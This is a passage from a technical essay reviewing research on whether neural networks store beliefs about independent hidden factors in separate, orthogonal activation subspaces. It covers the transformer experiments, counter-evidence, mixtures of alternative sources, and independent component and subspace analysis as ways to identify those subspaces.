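Both the regression and the vary-one analysis relied on the true factors, so someone with only the trained network and its 432 tokens could use neither. They could run PCA and find 11 dimensions, but they couldn't tell from that count whether the dimensions form five planes and a little extra or, say, two blocks of five dimensions and a line.

Shai and colleagues also mention that the predicted shapes are visible in planes spanned by pairs of principal components, without any regression. This is encouraging for an unsupervised search, but they knew which shapes to look for, so all the evidence that the subspaces exist is supervised.

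### Factors that influence one another

In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the five factors in a chain. The first Mess3 factor runs as before, and each later factor switches among three or four sets of parameters depending on the sub-token that the previous factor just emitted. The theory still allows separate beliefs because the observed token reveals every sub-token. Regression again recovered all five belief geometries, and 10 dimensions captured 95% of the variance. The vary-one analysis doesn't work here because freezing four factors also restricts the fifth. The main results for the chain are therefore the recovered geometries and the number of dimensions, and neither establishes that the subspaces are orthogonal.

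Ehrlich and colleagues extended the tests to agents that respond to each other in loops. In one version, modelled on the game of telephone, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. They trained five transformers for each number of agents from two to five. With three or more agents, the activations needed as many components as separate beliefs would, give or take one, while joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many. Changing the width of the residual stream from 60 to 240 made little difference.

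Ehrlich and colleagues also used subspace patching to test whether the networks use these beliefs. They replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, then compared the network's output with what an ideal observer would predict after the same change. In most set-ups, the edit moved the output at least 96% of the way to the ideal observer's prediction. It worked much less well in loops containing the two-state process with states U and V described earlier. In the worst case, the edit left the output further from that prediction than no edit would have, and they have no explanation for this yet.

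The evidence for orthogonality was weaker than the evidence for the predicted number of dimensions. To find where the network stores each belief, Ehrlich and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted activations from beliefs. Between 13% and 58% of each factor's subspace lay within the subspaces of the other factors. The subspaces are therefore not orthogonal, even though the networks' beliefs about interacting agents can be edited more or less separately.

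The same analysis suggests that "the subspace of a factor" can mean two different things. The directions from which a regression best reads a belief were nearly orthogonal to the directions in which the activation moves when that belief changes. Ehrlich and colleagues suspect that the regression sometimes relies on faint copies of the belief that have little effect on the output. The vary-one analysis finds the directions of movement and ordinary regression finds the directions for reading, so the two methods can find different subspaces for the same factor.

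This work is not a fully independent replication, because two of its four authors also worked on the five-factor experiments and its code builds on the code from those experiments. As of early December 2026, no unconnected group appears to have published a repeat of the five-factor experiments. However, another five-factor model, discussed below with sparse autoencoders, did show entanglement between factors.

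### Noise and the case for an inductive bias

Shai and colleagues also tested the hypothesis's prediction for data that doesn't factor exactly. They passed the tokens of the five independent factors through a noisy channel, which correlates the beliefs about the factors, as worked out above for two factors. They trained networks at eight noise levels, from no noise to a channel that replaces half of all tokens at random.

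At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later. With up to 5% noise, the final spread of variance was almost the same as without noise. From 10% upwards, the networks used more components as the noise increased, but even at 50% the result was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. Shai and colleagues conclude that the factored layout is an attractor, which training reaches quickly and moves away from only under sustained pressure to predict better.

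I think the noise runs are weaker evidence for a bias towards factoring than this suggests. Even without noise, the activations dropped below 10 dimensions before they rose to 11, so training seems to pass through a low-dimensional phase anyway. A network with no special tendency to factor would do the same if it learned the strongest regularities first and the weak correlations later. Learning the correlations may also help the network very little, as in the two-factor example. The networks in the main experiments were also too narrow for the full joint layout, which may partly explain the gap that remained at 50% noise.

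A fairer test would use a process whose best 10-dimensional approximation is not the factored one, because a bias towards factoring and a bias towards few dimensions would then lead to different results.

### Recurrent networks

Shai and colleagues repeated the independent-factor experiment with other architectures, which tests whether the tendency is peculiar to transformers. They used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a variant with a more elaborate memory. Linear maps to all five beliefs existed in every model.

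The dimension counts for recurrent networks were mixed. An RNN with a state of 32 numbers behaved much like the transformers, with 10 components accounting for about 95% of the variance. With 64 numbers it used about 16, and an LSTM spread its variance similarly with only 32. An RNN with 256 numbers had room for the joint layout but ended up much closer to the factored one. These networks also avoid the joint layout, but their dimension counts match the prediction less closely than the transformers' do. Shai and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the architecture or from how training proceeds.

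### Could the output layer explain the result?

Transformers might produce few dimensions and right angles in this experiment for a reason that has little to do with beliefs about hidden states. (The argument that follows is the present author's reasoning and not a published finding.)

The scores that a transformer exponentiates in its last step, called the softmax, are linear functions of the final activation, apart from a rescaling. They have to match the logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a constant that all tokens share. For independent factors with sub-tokens z₁ to z₅,

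log P(x) = log P₁(z₁) + log P₂(z₂) + … + log P₅(z₅)

so each factor adds its own contribution to the scores. Ehrlich and colleagues supply a published version of the starting point, since they write the probability of the next token as a product of one term per agent, but they don't draw any conclusion from it about dimension.

With two factors and two sub-tokens each, the scores of the four tokens can vary in three ways:

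| Token | Sub-tokens | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0, 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Changing the forecast for factor 1 adds a multiple of the first column of numbers to the scores, and changing the forecast for factor 2 adds a multiple of the second column, which is perpendicular to the first. The third column matters only if the sub-tokens are correlated.

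In the five-factor experiment, each Mess3 factor contributes two such patterns and each Bloch Walk factor contributes three, for a total of 12 out of a possible 431. These 12 patterns form five mutually orthogonal groups. A network that stored only its next-token forecast could therefore have activations in at most 12 dimensions, and in five orthogonal subspaces if the output matrix preserves angles. The experiment found 11 dimensions, or 12 for the combined vary-one data.

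In the five-factor experiments, the belief about a factor's hidden state and the forecast of its next sub-token contain the same information. If η_i is the probability that a Mess3 factor is in state i, the probability that its next sub-token is i is 0.26 + 0.22 η_i, so the belief can be calculated from the forecast. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this one-to-one correspondence and limit their claims to the geometry of the predictive information. The 2024 study of single processes included a process in which many different beliefs give the same forecast, but the five-factor experiments have no such control. They also measure activations after the last layer. The network uses these only to predict the next token, because later positions use activations from earlier layers.

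The right angles in the table also depend on the regular design. Without token D, the patterns for the two factors would meet at 60 degrees (after removing the shared constant). In the experiment, every combination of sub-tokens has its own token, but the vocabulary of a real language is far from such a complete grid.

However, there is evidence that activations can have many more dimensions than the forecast. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of agents with five hidden states each, and hid one agent's tokens. This left three possible tokens, so the forecast had two dimensions. Yet it took 27 or 28 components on average to explain 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer. It took 16 for networks that saw both agents' tokens, and fewer than for the networks with hidden tokens in all ten comparisons.

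The last layer therefore retained far more than the forecast, and it used more dimensions when hidden tokens made separate beliefs insufficient, as the theory predicts. This difference disappeared at 80% of the variance, where all these networks used about six components. The softmax may still explain why the subspaces were orthogonal in the five-factor experiment. Settling this would require an experiment that measures earlier layers and uses several independent factors whose beliefs the next-token forecast doesn't reveal.

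### The opposing view

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, which is nearly the opposite of the Factored World Hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network encodes one regularity several times in disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another.

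Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Because there are so few inputs, each neuron's responses to all possible inputs can be displayed as a picture. They started with a drawing of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm modified the networks that drew them. They then took a second network with the same architecture and random initial weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

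The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their internal representations differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink without changing the rest of the image. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

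One objection is that the trained network might be well organised along directions that don't coincide with single neurons. Shai and colleagues find their factors along such directions. Kumar and colleagues reply that the disorder remains when they view the activations along principal components, and when they change the weights in random directions. The second check is more convincing, because PCA can mix two factors of similar variance even when they can be cleanly separated.

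Their evidence from language models is more indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues rightly point out that better behaviour doesn't show that the representation has improved. By the same logic, the original mistake is only weak evidence about GPT-3's representation.

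Later work supports the premise that networks with identical behaviour can have different internal representations. *Learning the identity* (2026) points out that later layers can undo any invertible change to an internal representation, so the representation a network learns depends on its starting weights and its training. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents did the breeding. One of their skulls also changed smoothly under perturbation, and it was less fractured than a skull optimised directly by gradient descent. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that most learning algorithms miss factored solutions because they are rare among a problem's solutions. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that is meant to push networks towards factored solutions.

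Shai and colleagues respond to Kumar and colleagues only by remarking that their own results give reason for optimism about representations. I don't think either set of experiments refutes the other, because the training problems are so different. The skull is one fixed picture, and a network can fit its two halves separately without losing accuracy. The five-factor data has about 10²¹ possible eight-token sequences, so a network that treated each combination as a special case would predict badly. Kumar and colleagues wonder whether training on many skulls would eventually unify the representation, but they leave that experiment to others.

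### Separate beliefs, shared attention heads

Shai and colleagues measure where activations lie, while Kumar and colleagues are concerned with how a network computes them. A network can keep factors separate in one of these respects but not the other. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (in the ICML 2026 listings) studies transformers trained on factored processes of this kind. These transformers represent beliefs in orthogonal subspaces, and the paper examines whether separate attention heads update those beliefs.

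An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and copies information from those positions into particular directions of the residual stream. To update the belief about a factor, the heads together have to deliver the right amount of evidence from each earlier token to that factor's subspace. The study finds that only this total is constrained, so one head may serve one factor, several heads may combine to serve one factor, or one head may contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process, which determines how quickly old evidence about each factor goes out of date.

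In the five-factor data, the influence of a past state shrinks to 55% with each step for a Mess3 factor and to 10% for a Bloch Walk. Because this rate is the same for all three Mess3 factors, they need the same weighting of earlier tokens, and a single head could supply it by copying each factor's evidence into a different plane. Such a head's attention pattern alone would not reveal which factor it serves. The study proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention weights with the directions of copying to recover what arrives in each subspace.

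A language model shows signs of similar sharing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler components, and most of the components that determine where attention goes have weight in every head of their layer. The paper notes that this is weak evidence, because a head can contain some of a component's weight without contributing much to its effect. But if the heads do share these components, sorting heads by function would be a poor way to find the model's factors, even if the factors' subspaces in the residual stream are perfectly orthogonal.

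## What happens when the parts are alternatives, of which only one is present?

The weather and the writer's mood both affect every page of a diary. But a reader who starts in the middle of an unknown text may not know whether it is a diary, a recipe or a repair manual. Each of these possible sources has its own hidden states, and only one of them produced the text. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) work out what a predictor should store in this case and test the answer on a small transformer.

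A process is ergodic if one long enough sample shows all of its statistics. A mixture of diaries and recipes is nonergodic, because you can't learn how diaries read from a recipe, however long it is. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that text scraped from the internet is also nonergodic. A predictor has to narrow down the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude.

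### Two coins

The simplest example has two coins. Someone secretly picks one at random and flips it again and again. Say that coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.4. The sequence heads, heads, tails then has these probabilities:

- coin A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128
- coin B: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096

The coins were equally likely at the start, so the probability that it is coin A is now 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.096), or about 0.571. Four heads and a tail, in any order, would raise it to 0.842.

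Each head doubles the odds in favour of coin A, and each tail divides them by three. Twenty flips of coin A typically give 16 heads and 4 tails, which makes the odds about 809 to 1. An unlucky run can still favour the wrong coin for a while.

The numerator for coin A depends only on coin A, and coin B enters only through the total in the denominator. This also holds for sources with hidden states of their own.

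### Each source's belief, scaled by its probability

Ray and colleagues combine several HMMs into one that has all of their hidden states. For each token, the operator of the combined process is a direct sum:

T^(x) = T_A^(x) ⊕ T_B^(x)

The direct sum, written ⊕, places the two matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros everywhere else. The zeros prevent the process from moving from one source to the other. A tensor product describes parts that run at the same time. Two sources with three states each have 6 hidden states under a direct sum and 9 under a tensor product.

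Write w_A and w_B for the probabilities of the two sources, and η_A and η_B for the beliefs about each source's hidden states if that source is the true one. The full belief is the list [w_A η_A, w_B η_B]. When token x arrives, the zeros in the operator keep the two parts of the list separate:

[w_A η_A T_A^(x), w_B η_B T_B^(x)]

Let p_A = η_A T_A^(x) **1** be the probability that source A gave to this token, and define p_B in the same way. The entries of the list now add up to w_A p_A + w_B p_B. Dividing by this total gives a list of the same form as before, with

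η_A′ = η_A T_A^(x) / p_A

w_A′ = w_A p_A / (w_A p_A + w_B p_B)

The belief about A's hidden states changes exactly as it would if A were the only source. The weights shift towards whichever source gave the token more probability.

For example, let source A be the zero-one-random process described earlier and source B a fair coin that emits 0 or 1, with equal weights at the start:

| Tokens so far | Belief if the source is A (S0, S1, SR) | Weight on A | Entries for A in the full belief | Entry for the coin |
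|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6, 0, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/5 | 2/5, 0, 0 | 3/5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 4/7 | 0, 4/7, 0 | 3/7 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 8/11 | 0, 0, 8/11 | 3/11 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | none (impossible under A) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The first 1 changes the belief about A's state but not the weights, because it had probability 1/2 under both sources. The second 1 determines which state A would be in and also makes A less likely.

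A's three entries are the coordinates of a point in a triangle that grows with the weight on A, from a single point at the origin when the weight is 0 to its full size when the weight is 1. Together, the triangles of all sizes form a pyramid with its tip at the origin, which Ray and colleagues call a cone. Because the weights add up to one, one source's triangle can grow only if others shrink.

How fast this happens depends on how the sources differ. Riechers and colleagues give the example of text about either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka, where a single occurrence of the name identifies the source. In the table, the sources share their tokens, but A cannot produce some sequences, so seeing one of them rules A out. Both coins can produce any sequence, so the observer becomes increasingly confident but never certain.

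### The experiment with two sources

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 127 tokens. Each sequence came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings, chosen with equal probability. Both processes use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals the source.

A linear map from the residual stream after the third layer recovered the weighted beliefs with an R² of about 0.985 on held-out contexts, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The two cones formed during training, and the map's error fell along with the network's prediction error. Across contexts that left little doubt about the source, the final-layer activations occupied fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts.

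The beliefs cover six hidden states, so they vary in five dimensions: two for the position in each triangle and one for the weight. The next-token forecast covers three tokens, so it varies in only two dimensions. The network therefore represents much more than its forecast. The five-factor experiments could not show this because the forecast determined the beliefs in those experiments. Like the earlier regressions, this regression relied on the correct beliefs and did not test whether the subspaces are orthogonal.

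The geometry was cleanest when the network's initial weights were small. Ray and colleagues suggest that small weights may put the network in the "rich" regime, where training changes the internal features substantially, rather than the "lazy" regime, where they stay close to their random starting point. A language model trained with other settings may therefore have a messier version of this geometry, even if its data has the right structure.

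### Other ways to store the same beliefs

Other layouts are possible, as Ray and colleagues point out in a note. The cones follow from assuming that the network updates its stored vector linearly, apart from normalisation, and reads token probabilities off that vector linearly. Without these assumptions, a network could keep each source's belief at full size and store the weights separately. This layout would hold the same information in the same five dimensions, but its triangles would not shrink.

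The high R² is some evidence for the cones. A linear map can't multiply a belief by a weight, so it can't rebuild the cones exactly from the separate layout. It could still approximate them, and running the same regression on the separate layout would show how closely.

Other results suggest that networks sometimes use a separate layout. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from one of three biased dice, or from one of three Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. They averaged the activations over many sequences from each source to get one vector per source. In most layers, an activation was close to a weighted sum of these vectors plus a vector for the current token, and the weights closely tracked the correct probabilities of the sources. When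 the researchers set the weights to random values, the networks' predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of sources.

The state of a Markov chain is the current token, whichever chain is running. So a network that adds the same token vector for every source stores the source and the state separately.

This description fails in the last layers of the Markov chain network, where the interaction between source and token accounts for about half of the variance among their combinations. The cones would produce such an interaction. Three chains and six tokens give 18 combinations, which can differ in 17 independent ways, of which 2 concern only the source, 5 only the token and 10 the interaction. Cones of equal size would therefore put about 59% of this variance in the interaction. But a network that stored only its forecast would show about the same share, so we can't use this measurement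 to distinguish the two.

Both layouts also assume a manageable number of distinct sources. Ray and colleagues note that a bag of infinitely many coins would need infinitely many cones, although counts of heads and tails would be enough to predict the next flip. They leave open whether a network would then store beliefs or compute them from running tallies. Yan and colleagues found some evidence on this by adding many rarer dice or chains to the training data. The networks then relied less on remembered sources and more on statistics of the context, which they kept in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the source vectors. Disrupting that subspace removed at least 95% of what the networks gained from context on unfamiliar dice and chains, but at most 4% on the three main ones.

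### Evidence from language models

Yan and colleagues also gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. They fitted its activations as weighted sums of three persona vectors built from other statements. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. These weights can't be compared with the correct probabilities, which aren't known, and a single vector per persona can't show what the model represents about a persona's own hidden states.

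Balcells and colleagues studied beliefs within a source. Their language models had never seen the HMMs in the prompts, so the models had to infer both the process and its current state. For the model shown in the main figures, forecasts improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that by then the model has settled on a process and mainly tracks its hidden state. They fitted their main regressions only to positions after the first 15,000 tokens, where the weights on the candidate processes should have stopped changing much. Neither study shows that a multidimensional belief in a language model grows or shrinks with the probability of its source.

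### Which subspaces to search for

When every factor has a value at every token, a method can look for one fixed split of activation space into blocks, as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) does. When the factors are alternatives, the method needs many subspaces, of which only a few are active at a time. Ray and colleagues call these "sparse dense subspaces", because few are active but each active one uses all of its dimensions.

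A fixed orthogonal split also needs too many dimensions if there are many sources. Ten thousand three-state sources would need 20,000 dimensions for their separate beliefs and 9,999 for the weights. A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions could hold them only in superposition. Early in a text, many sources may still have significant weight, so their subspaces would interfere more. Methods that assume few active subspaces should therefore better fit activations from later in the text.

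Real text plausibly needs both kinds of structure. If the source is a diary, weather and mood are both present, and the operator for the diary's hidden states can still be a tensor product. If the diary has two three-state factors and a recipe has one, a joint belief over the source and its hidden state needs 11 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each factor need only 7, two for each of the three factors and one for the probability that the source is the diary. Keeping these beliefs separate loses no information when the source is uncertain, because each source's beliefs update independently of the other's.

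Real sources can overlap. Diaries and newspapers both describe the weather, for example, and it is not clear whether a network would store it once or twice. Ray and colleagues regard this overlap as an important open question. Texts can also change source partway through, as when a novel quotes a letter, but the zeros in the direct sum rule out such changes.

The weights sum to one, which also makes the subspaces statistically dependent. If the diary has a weight of 0.95, all other sources together have 0.05, so a large value in the diary's subspace implies small values in all the others. With N interchangeable sources, the correlation between any two weights is −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for two sources but only about −0.01 for a hundred. But the total correlation, which measures the dependence among all the weights together, rises from 0.69 nats for two sources to 0.99 for a hundred if the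 source is always known and all are equally likely. A method that checks subspaces only in pairs could miss this dependence.

Existing methods make assumptions that conflict with this dependence. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) motivates its dictionary of subspaces with a model in which each subspace switches on independently of the others, but weights that must add up to one cannot vary independently. Huang and Hahn assume that mutually exclusive features share a subspace, and they merge subspaces that carry too much information about each other. Given two alternative Mess3 sources, their method might therefore return a single five-dimensional block. That result would be defensible, because the two sources can also be treated as one factor with six hidden states, but it would not separate them.

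## Is statistical independence enough to identify the subspaces?

Finding the subspaces without labels requires an assumption about what makes one split of activation space better than another. The oldest such assumption is that the factors are statistically independent, so that across many texts the position in one subspace gives no information about the position in any other. Statisticians worked out long ago when this assumption is enough to identify the subspaces. Their results are very useful when the factors are independent, but less so when they influence one another.

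### Two axes in a square

Suppose a network stores two factors along perpendicular lines. Across many texts, the two coordinates are independent and each is uniform between −1 and 1, so the activations fill a square. Both coordinates have variance 1/3 and their covariance is zero, so the variance is 1/3 in every direction. PCA therefore cannot distinguish the factors' axes from any other perpendicular pair.

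We can identify the factors' axes from the shape of the distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a coordinate is, and for a coordinate u with density p it equals −∫ p(u) ln p(u) du. A uniform coordinate on [−1, 1] has entropy ln 2, so the two factors' entropies sum to 1.386 nats. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has a triangular density between −√2 and √2, with entropy 1/2 + ln √2, and the sum rises to 1.693 nats. For an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the sum is 2 ln 2 + 2 ln cos θ + tan θ.

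| Rotation away from the factors' axes | Summed entropy, uniform factors | Summed entropy, Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.386 | 1.739 |
| 10° | 1.532 | 1.739 |
| 20° | 1.626 | 1.739 |
| 30° | 1.676 | 1.739 |
| 45° | 1.693 | 1.739 |

The joint entropy of the two coordinates is 1.386 nats at every angle, because a rotation doesn't stretch the square. Their total correlation is the sum of their separate entropies minus this joint entropy. At 45 degrees it is 0.307 nats, because a point near a corner of the square has an extreme value on one new axis and must be near zero on the other. Since the joint entropy is constant, minimising the sum also minimises the total correlation, and so finds the factors.

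The last column shows the exception, which is two independent Gaussian factors with the same variance. They form the round blob described at the start, and the coordinates along any two perpendicular axes are also independent Gaussians.

### Comon's condition

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) generalised this idea to any number of factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear transformation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. PCA only makes them uncorrelated, which Comon describes as independence up to second order.

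The model behind ICA is x = Az + μ, where x is the observed vector, z holds the hidden sources, A is the matrix that mixes them and μ is a constant. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full proof of Comon's main result. Suppose A is square and invertible, and the sources are mutually independent and non-constant. If at most one source is Gaussian, then every other way of writing x as a linear mixture of independent sources uses the same sources, apart from their order, scale, sign and offset. The limit of one Gaussian source can't be relaxed, because two Gaussian sources allow the free rotation in the last column of the table.

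ICA often starts by whitening the data, which means rescaling them to variance 1 in every direction. After this step, A is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so in 12 dimensions there are 66 unknown angles instead of 144 matrix entries. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes ICA as a rotation of the principal components towards the least Gaussian directions. This works because a sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than its parts. For example, the sum of two variables with flat densities can have a triangular density.

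Comon's theorem doesn't require the factors to lie at right angles. If a network stored the weather along one line and the mood along another at 60 degrees to it, ICA could still find both lines. The Gaussian exception is also less of a problem here, because a belief about an HMM's states consists of probabilities, which are bounded, and so can never be exactly Gaussian. However, a belief with a nearly Gaussian distribution would take a great deal of data to locate.

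Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable even when Gaussian noise of any covariance is added to x, as long as A has full column rank and no source contains an independent Gaussian part. A bounded belief always meets the second condition. The first is more restrictive because it rules out superposition. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives an exact condition under which A can be recovered when the sources outnumber the observed dimensions.

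### From lines to planes

Beliefs about a Mess3 factor lie in a triangle, and their two coordinates depend on each other. Ordinary ICA doesn't fit such a factor because it assumes that all coordinates are independent. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) assumes independence only between groups of coordinates and allows any dependence within a group. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) applied a version of ISA to photographs, looking for subspaces in which the lengths of the projections were as independent as possible. The lengths behaved like complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a pattern even if it shifts slightly.

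ISA needs a rule for what counts as a group, because merging two independent planes gives a four-dimensional subspace that is still independent of the rest, which would allow many valid answers. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis requires every group to be irreducible, meaning that no linear transformation can split it into smaller independent parts. He states a theorem that the decomposition is then unique, apart from the order of the groups and the choice of coordinates within each, if the data have a finite covariance and no independent Gaussian part. Any Gaussian part stays as one block that can't be divided further. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) sketches a proof and likewise doesn't restrict the sizes of the groups.

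For data like those in the five-factor experiment, the theorem implies that activations at the same position in many sequences determine the five planes, provided the network stores the five independent beliefs linearly. PCA does not guarantee this. The three Mess3 factors have identical settings, so if a network stored them at the same scale, their six directions would have equal variance and PCA could not divide them into three planes. The pairs of principal components that sorted tokens by sub-token suggest that the trained network used somewhat different scales.

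Requiring irreducible subspaces can still split a single factor. After one token, the belief about a Bloch Walk factor is at one of four equally likely points, the corners of a square. Two independent coin flips produce the same pattern, so ISA would split this plane into two lines. After two tokens, there are 13 possible points, and the plane can no longer be split this way. Two independent coordinates would arrange the points in a grid with at least two rows and two columns, which is impossible because 13 is prime.

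Finding the subspaces is harder than proving that they are unique. Theis's algorithm whitens the data and computes a set of matrices from fourth-order statistics. In the right coordinates, every entry that links two independent groups is zero, so the algorithm searches for a single rotation that makes all the matrices block-diagonal. Theis tested this step on 100 artificial 40 × 40 matrices with noise. It recovered all ten blocks, which ranged in size from one to six, after Theis set a threshold below which entries were treated as zero.

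An easier method is to run ordinary ICA and then group the resulting coordinates. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006) proves that this works for some kinds of source, including two-dimensional sources whose distribution is unchanged by a quarter turn. The Bloch Walk beliefs have this symmetry, but the Mess3 beliefs repeat only after a third of a turn, so this condition doesn't cover them. Theis tested the method on a mixture of one plane and one line, running each of three ICA algorithms 100 times. None recovered the original mixing matrix, but two of the three found the plane and the line.

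### When the mixing is curved

All of this assumes that the factors enter the activations linearly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that without this or some other restriction, independence is not enough. For any set of independent factors with a density, they construct infinitely many other sets of variables with the same distribution, but each new variable depends on all of the original factors.

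We can follow their construction with the two uniform factors. Take a point where the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.

1. Replace each value by the share of the distribution below it, which gives 0.75 and 0.50.
2. Replace each share by the value with that share below it in a standard Gaussian distribution, which gives 0.674 and 0.
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives 0.477 and 0.477.
4. Reverse the first two steps, which gives 0.367 and 0.367.

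The second step turns the square into a round Gaussian cloud, the third rotates the cloud, which leaves its distribution unchanged, and the fourth turns it back into a square. The new pair is again independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. An observer who allows any smooth, invertible mixing can't tell whether the old pair or the new one generated the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and rebuild it from them. They used six methods, seven data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. Each method was meant to put each factor of the image, such as shape or position, into its own number. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for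 the rest.

The study also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. When the settings that did best on one data set and measure of success were applied to a different data set and measure, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 54.9% of trials.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to factors that a network stores linearly. The construction above bends straight lines into curves, so a method limited to linear transformations would never produce the false pair. The regressions on small transformers support the assumption of linearity, at least for artificial data. But if a language model stores some factors nonlinearly, the theorem applies to those factors.

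### Time, labels and sparsity

Extra structure in the data can make the sources identifiable when independence alone does not. Locatello and colleagues consider time-series data especially promising, because Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2016 that time structure can make even nonlinear mixtures identifiable. A 2018 paper by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner extends the approach to auxiliary variables, which are any extra observations that change how the sources are distributed.

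A linear example shows why an auxiliary variable helps. Suppose two Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in diaries, but the first has variance 4 in letters. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees keeps the coordinates independent in diaries but gives them a correlation of 0.6 in letters. Only the factors' own axes give independent coordinates in both genres, so knowing the genre of each text resolves the ambiguity.

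Differences in how factors change over time can also help identify subspaces in a residual stream. On average, a belief returns to its long-run mean at a rate that depends on the factor, and this rate is slower for Mess3 than for a Bloch Walk. Comparing activations at successive positions could therefore separate the six Mess3 dimensions from the four Bloch Walk dimensions, even if all the beliefs were Gaussian, but it could not separate the three Mess3 factors from one another because they share a rate.

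Sparsity helps because it makes the axes visible. If each of two independent factors is exactly zero 90% of the time, 81% of the points are at the origin, 18% lie on one of two lines through it, and only 1% lie elsewhere. The lines are the factors' axes. They remain visible even if the factors never occur together, so sparsity can identify factors that are far from independent. But it doesn't help with factors that are always active, such as those in the five-factor experiment.

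Fel and colleagues derive their penalty on the number of active subspaces from a similar assumption. Their derivation takes the dictionary of subspaces as given, so it justifies a way of choosing which subspaces are active but does not prove that the activations determine the dictionary.

### What next-token prediction pins down

Researchers have separately studied how far the training objective determines a network's representation. In the last layer, the score of a token y after a context x is the inner product f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector for the token. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix M, and every g(y) by the inverse of M's transpose, leaves all scores unchanged. Next-token predictions can therefore determine the final activations only up to an invertible linear map.

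Roeder and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under suitable conditions, if two models make the same predictions and their activations have the same number of dimensions, their representations differ by at most a linear map. *All or None* (2024) characterises the models that make the same predictions even when their dimensions differ. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves an identifiability result that relates next-token prediction to the hidden concepts behind a text. This result covers only the last layer and assumes a condition on how concepts generate tokens that is hard to verify in practice. Extending such results to intermediate layers remains an open problem, which matters because linear representations often appear there and may fade before the output.

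The leftover linear map can turn perpendicular subspaces into oblique ones, so two models with identical predictions may differ in whether their factors are orthogonal. But the map can't make independent variables dependent. If two such models store independent factors linearly, ISA would find corresponding subspaces in both, while a method that relies on right angles might work on only one.

This question is about many possible networks, but a researcher usually has the activations of only one, and its fixed angles may well be informative.

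### Beliefs that are separate but correlated

The most serious problem for the residual stream is that ISA requires the beliefs about different factors to be independent as they vary from one context to another. The theory of factored representations implies only that, after any given context, the joint belief is a product of one belief per factor. Shai and colleagues point out in an appendix that this independence within each context doesn't imply independence across contexts.

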